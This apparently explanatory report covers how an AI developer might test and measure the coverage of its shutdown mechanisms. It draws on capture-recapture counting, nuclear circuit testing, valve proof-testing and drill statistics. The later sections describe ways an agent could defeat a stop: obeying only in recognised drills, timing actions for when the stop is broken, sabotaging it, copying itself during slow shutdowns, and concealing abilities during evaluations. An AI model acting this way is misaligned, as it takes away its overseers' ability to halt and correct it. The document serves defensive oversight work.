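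No single switch can stop every AI incident. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that different incidents call for different interventions. A developer might stop a malicious customer by blocking internet addresses or restricting access to the model, but an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures and more coordination. Broader measures also tend to disrupt more people uninvolved in the incident.

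Like a European trading firm with several kill switches, the imagined developer could test each of its own switches separately on canaries, then measure the time from a single decision until all of them have taken effect. In the case of the malicious customer, it would test whether it can block one account without affecting the others.

Some customers may hold their own copies of the model, which the developer cannot shut down. Gulf News argues that any shutdown promise should explain such limits. The developer should list these copies in its test report, name the people who can stop them, and ask those people to run the canary stage themselves.

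## Measuring how much a shutdown test covers

Once the imagined developer has run its staged test and listed the copies it can't reach, customers and regulators will want to know how much the test covered. The developer might report that its stop order reached 900 of its 940 known workloads (running programs), or 96%. That figure could be correct even if engineers had used the same button every time, on quiet weekday afternoons, and had looked only for obvious faults.

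The 96% describes only the systems that the test reached. The developer also needs to report which stop routes it used, under what conditions, and which types of failure the test could have revealed. Averaging the four figures could hide a low score in one of them.

### Systems missing from the records

The total of 940 is uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI missed a running model because its staff were working from an incomplete list. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies, advises companies to keep inventories and map the ways an agent could copy a model or run one unmonitored.

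A developer can estimate how many cases its records miss by comparing two lists, a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals, and *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate how many deaths appeared in neither official nor church records. If *a* cases appear on both lists, *b* only on the first and *c* only on the second, the estimated number missing from both is *bc/a*.

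Suppose the orchestrators' records list 900 workloads, a scan of network traffic finds 800, and 760 appear on both. Together they list 760 + 140 + 40 = 940 different workloads. The records include 760 of the 800 that the scan found, or 95%. If they also include 95% of all workloads, the true total is 900 / 0.95, or about 947. That leaves about 7 workloads that neither source lists, which matches the formula's 140 × 40 / 760.

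The estimate assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a workload more likely to appear on the other. In practice, both methods easily find an ordinary job on an ordinary machine but have trouble finding a program that an agent has started on a forgotten machine. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that such differences make lists related. Related lists overlap more than independent ones would, so each looks more complete than it is and the estimated total is too low.

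If agents had started 100 programs that neither method could detect, the three counts would not change and the estimate would still be 947. The true total would be 1,040, and a stop order that reached 900 workloads would have covered 87% of them instead of 95%. The usual margin of error, about six workloads either way, does not account for such undetected programs.

The Bohol researchers merged two official sources that depended heavily on each other before comparing them with the church records. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists, because a third is needed to assess whether two are related. The developer could use the cloud companies' bills as its third list, though programs missing from all three would still go uncounted.

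Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If engineers failed to recognise 20 of the 760 shared workloads because the two lists used different names, the estimate would rise from 947 to 973. The lists also have to describe the same moment, because programs start and finish constantly.

### Routes tested from end to end

Nuclear plants learned in the 1990s that their tests skipped parts of the circuits that carry safety signals. NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996) describes gaps that the owner of the Fermi 2 reactor found when it reviewed its procedures in 1994. Technicians had tested the instruments and the electrical equipment those instruments controlled, but not the conductors between them. They also had not separately tested each signal that could start the emergency generators, so one could fail unnoticed while another still worked, as at Salem.

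The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* points out that testing from A to B, then B to C, then C to D does not always show that A can reach D.

The NRC told plants to compare their circuit diagrams with their test procedures. An AI developer could similarly draw every route from an alarm, or a person with authority, to each mechanism that halts an agent. If it has 12 routes, it might have tested nine by themselves from end to end, two in separate pieces, and one only in drills where another route was also working. Its coverage is then 75% if it counts only the routes shown to work by themselves, 92% if it adds the two tested in pieces, and 100% if it adds the last one.

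A main agent may hand tasks to sub-agents, which can keep running after it stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that the main agent pass its shutdown on to its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case it loses contact. These safeguards need separate tests. To test the first, testers stop the main agent normally and check that the shutdown order reaches the sub-agents. To test the second, they kill the main agent before it can pass the order on, and check that the sub-agents stop when their time limits expire.

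A gap in route coverage does not mean the stop is broken. The NRC thought the untested parts of the reactor circuits were probably very small, and its staff knew of no real event in which such a gap had disabled a safety system. They still wanted the gaps closed because a fault there could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Conditions and their combinations

A developer with four sites might want to test shutdown under three levels of load, with day or night staff, and with the usual login system working or down. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. A year of monthly drills could include every site, load, shift and login state at least once, so the developer could claim to have tested 100% of its conditions. But the 12 drills would cover at most 12 of the 48 combinations, or 25%.

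The difference matters because several failures in other industries happened only under a combination of conditions. Cloudflare's kill switch failed only on one type of rule, in the older of two programs, for customers with a particular set-up. With careful planning, 12 drills can include every pair of conditions, such as night staff with heavy load, but not every group of three.

Nuclear regulators vary exercise scenarios over time. NRC guidance on emergency exercises refers to an eight-year cycle that includes a simulated attack on the plant. Under the guidance, events in a scenario should also take about as long as they really would, including the time staff need to put on protective equipment. If a shutdown drill gives responders everything they need at the start, the measured time to stop will be too short.

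Automated canary tests can cover far more combinations of conditions than drills with people. A program could choose the site, load and type of agent at random for each of 2,000 runs. *STADS* (2018) applies to software testing the methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. If each kind of failure is a species, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Six such kinds in 2,000 runs would give 0.3%. Engineers have to leave the faults unrepaired until the series ends, or no kind could appear twice.

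That 0.3% applies only to conditions that the program can generate. If the program never simulates a login failure, 2,000 runs don't test shutdown during one.

### Faults that a partial test can't find

Fully closing the emergency valve on a pipeline interrupts production, so some operators regularly test it by moving it only part of the way, perhaps 15%. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen estimate how many dangerous hidden failures such a test would find. The weights in their estimate come from an industry database and expert judgement.

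| How the valve fails | Share of dangerous hidden failures | Chance that a partial test could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| It starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| It starts late | 16% | 100% |
| It closes too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| It leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 65%. Rausand and Lundteigen then multiply this by 0.89, their score for how far to trust the test's results, which depends on whether testers have defined success clearly and check the position sensors. The final coverage is about 58%. An owner who saw only that figure would not know that the test can never find a leak.

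The frequent test and the full test each find their own share of the faults, so Rausand and Lundteigen split the familiar λτ/2 into two parts. With C as the share of hidden failures that the frequent test can find, τ as the time between frequent tests and T as the time between full tests,

average probability of failure on demand ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2

If a stop develops one hidden failure every ten years on average, monthly tests can find 90% of faults, and a full test is done every five years, the two parts are 0.4% and 2.5%. The table shows the effect of different improvements.

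| Testing plan | From faults the frequent test can find | From faults only the full test can find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly tests, C = 90%, full test every five years | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| The same, with weekly tests | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| The same as the top row, with C = 95% | 0.4% | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| The same as the top row, with a full test every year | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Running the canary tests four times as often would barely help this developer, but a full test every year would cut the total by more than two thirds. Replacing the 90% with the valve's 58% would raise the total in the top row to about 10%.

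Even a full test may miss some faults. According to Valve Magazine (2017), a test that only confirms that a valve can open and close completely is typically about 70% effective. Faults that no test can find stay hidden until a real demand occurs or someone replaces the equipment. For those faults, T is the remaining life of the stop.

### Planting faults to test the test

The result depends heavily on C, which Rausand and Lundteigen define as the chance that a test detects a failure when one is present. This definition lets developers measure C, rather than guess it, by planting known faults and counting how many the drill finds. Software engineers use a similar method called mutation testing, in which they make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests detect them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a way to estimate what share of the detectable changes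 a set of tests has caught so far.

The developer could plant faults like these at its canary sites:

- an expired password that the stop relies on;
- a cluster missing from the list of those to stop;
- an inference engine that keeps producing output after Control Room, or its equivalent, refuses permission;
- a wrong phone number for a cloud company;
- a program that starts new work when it stops hearing from its agent.

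Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent could trigger a program. A drill that checks only whether the agent has stopped would count as a success even if the program ran.

If the drill finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the best estimate of C is 80%, but with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere between about 56% and 94%. With monthly tests and a full test every five years, the average probability of failure would then be between about 2% and 10%.

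Planted faults also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If the same drill finds 80% of the planted faults and eight genuine ones, and genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 8 / 0.8 = 10 genuine faults, and two remain. More than two probably remain, because people plant the kinds of fault they already know about, and genuine faults are probably harder to find. For example, Cloudflare's engineers were unlikely to plant a bug that affected a type of rule they had never switched off, because nobody had imagined it.

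The staff running the drill should not know which faults to expect. Someone else should keep the list of planted faults, remove them all afterwards and repeat the drill to confirm they are gone.

### What a run of successful drills proves

A developer that has stopped its systems successfully in 12 monthly drills still has to estimate how reliable the stop is. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial reveals no side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple calculation for such cases.

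If the stop fails with probability p, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The calculation finds the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time. Any higher failure rate would make the record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

95% upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successful drills, with no failures | The failure rate could be as high as |
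|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A stop that passes every monthly drill for a year could therefore still fail more than one time in five. For larger samples, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure probability at about 3/n after n successes and no failures. The least demanding level of IEC 61511 requires an average failure probability below 10%, which would take 29 successes without a failure to demonstrate this way.

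Getting below 5% takes 59 monthly drills, or nearly five years. By then the developer will have replaced its models and much of its software, so the early drills will have tested a different system. Lu says that checks should be repeated when the relevant configuration changes. More frequent drills would help, but only if each one is a separate trial. Stopping 60 canaries with one order is a single trial of the order, because one fault, such as a broken login, could make all 60 fail together.

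*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also addresses how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before they reported none. Drills that rely on the control system's own report of success could miss a failure every time, yet the upper bound on the failure rate would still fall with each drill.

A test's coverage also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined records of harm from AI with the help of two language models and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. The developer can include such cases in its drills by starting the count at the alert, so that a drill fails if staff decide to wait too long.

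### Report the slowest stop

The median time to stop is a poor measure of the danger. In a drill with 940 workloads, the median might be 20 seconds, and 99% might stop within three minutes. The remaining nine could include an agent that runs for 47 minutes, long enough to copy itself elsewhere. The developer should report the median and the slowest time, and identify the slowest workload.

Rausand and Lundteigen count a valve that closes too late as a dangerous failure, just like one that never moves. A developer should likewise treat any workload that exceeds the time limit as a failure, even if it stops eventually. The developer also has to include workloads that were still running when observation ended. Leaving them out because they have no stopping time would make the average stopping time look better by removing the worst cases.

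The slowest drill time so far is not a safe maximum. If conditions stay the same from one drill to the next, each of 13 drills is equally likely to be the slowest, so after 12 drills there is a 1 in 13 chance, about 8%, that the next will take longer than any before it.

### When drills and emergencies differ

All these calculations assume that the drills resemble real demands. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the usual formulas assume, among other things, identical conditions in the test and the demand, and they call these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes realistic enough. For a valve, the resulting error may be modest. But an AI agent that can tell a drill from an emergency might obey only in drills. Fifty-nine successful drills would then give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, when the true rate in emergencies was 100%.

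The evidence is also weaker if agents recognise some of the drills, a risk that Biyani and colleagues tried to gauge. If agents recognised nine drills in ten and always obeyed in those, only about six of the 59 would be evidence of how they would behave in a real shutdown. Six successes give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. The developer could not calculate this bound, because it would not know how many drills the agents had recognised.

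An agent might also choose when to act. If the stop develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average and is tested yearly, the chance that it is broken is about 5% at a random time but almost 10% just before a test. An agent that knew the schedule could roughly double its chance of acting while the stop is broken by waiting until then.

An agent that could see whether the stop was working would do much better, because it could wait for a failure. The stop has a 63% chance of breaking at least once in ten years. More frequent tests don't change that chance and only shorten the time until someone repairs the stop. With monthly tests, a failure goes undetected for about two weeks on average, which is long enough for a program that needs only minutes. An agent with enough access could also break the stop deliberately, and the equipment's past failure rate would then be irrelevant.

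These problems affect some parts of the stop path more than others. A responder's phone number or a network cable is as likely to be out of order in a drill as in an emergency, provided no agent has interfered with it. The developer can publish ordinary failure bounds for those parts, but should keep them separate from results that depend on an agent's choice to obey.

### What adversarial testing adds

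Adversarial testers look for the conditions most likely to make the stop fail, instead of sampling typical ones. If just one of the 48 combinations of site, load, staffing and login defeats the stop, 12 drills on different combinations chosen at random will miss it three times in four. An attacker who can disable the login and wait for the night shift may find it within a day.

NIST advises developers to design their controls expecting that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. It recommends that both people and AI systems attack those controls before the developer relies on them. AI attackers are suitable only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems, because agents can escape a test, as they did in OpenAI's hacking evaluation.

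Unlike a drill report, a useful report on these results gives the hours the attackers spent, the access and documents they had, each method that worked, and how long each took to find. It also helps to plant weaknesses for the attackers to find. If they find only five of ten, they have probably missed genuine ones too, so their failure to defeat the shutdown is weak evidence that nobody can.

Adversarial testing does not produce a probability of failure. If attackers try 100 methods and all fail, the rule of three cannot be used to conclude that no more than about 3% of attempts would succeed, because the attackers chose those methods and they are not a random sample of what another attacker would try. Someone who thinks of a method that works can use it every time.

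An AI attacker can make a test faster and perhaps more inventive, but it may not use its full ability. Lu notes that a capable agent may conceal its abilities when it detects an evaluation. If the developer tests a shutdown mechanism with the same model that the mechanism may one day need to stop, a lack of successful attacks could mean either that the mechanism is strong or that the model concealed its abilities.

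Lu points out that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the task the agent is working on. For example, an engineer can see whether an agent's process is still running without having to outwit the agent. But the check works only where the engineer can look, and no number of failed attacks can put an upper limit on the risk that a more capable agent might move its work somewhere that neither the drill nor the attackers considered.
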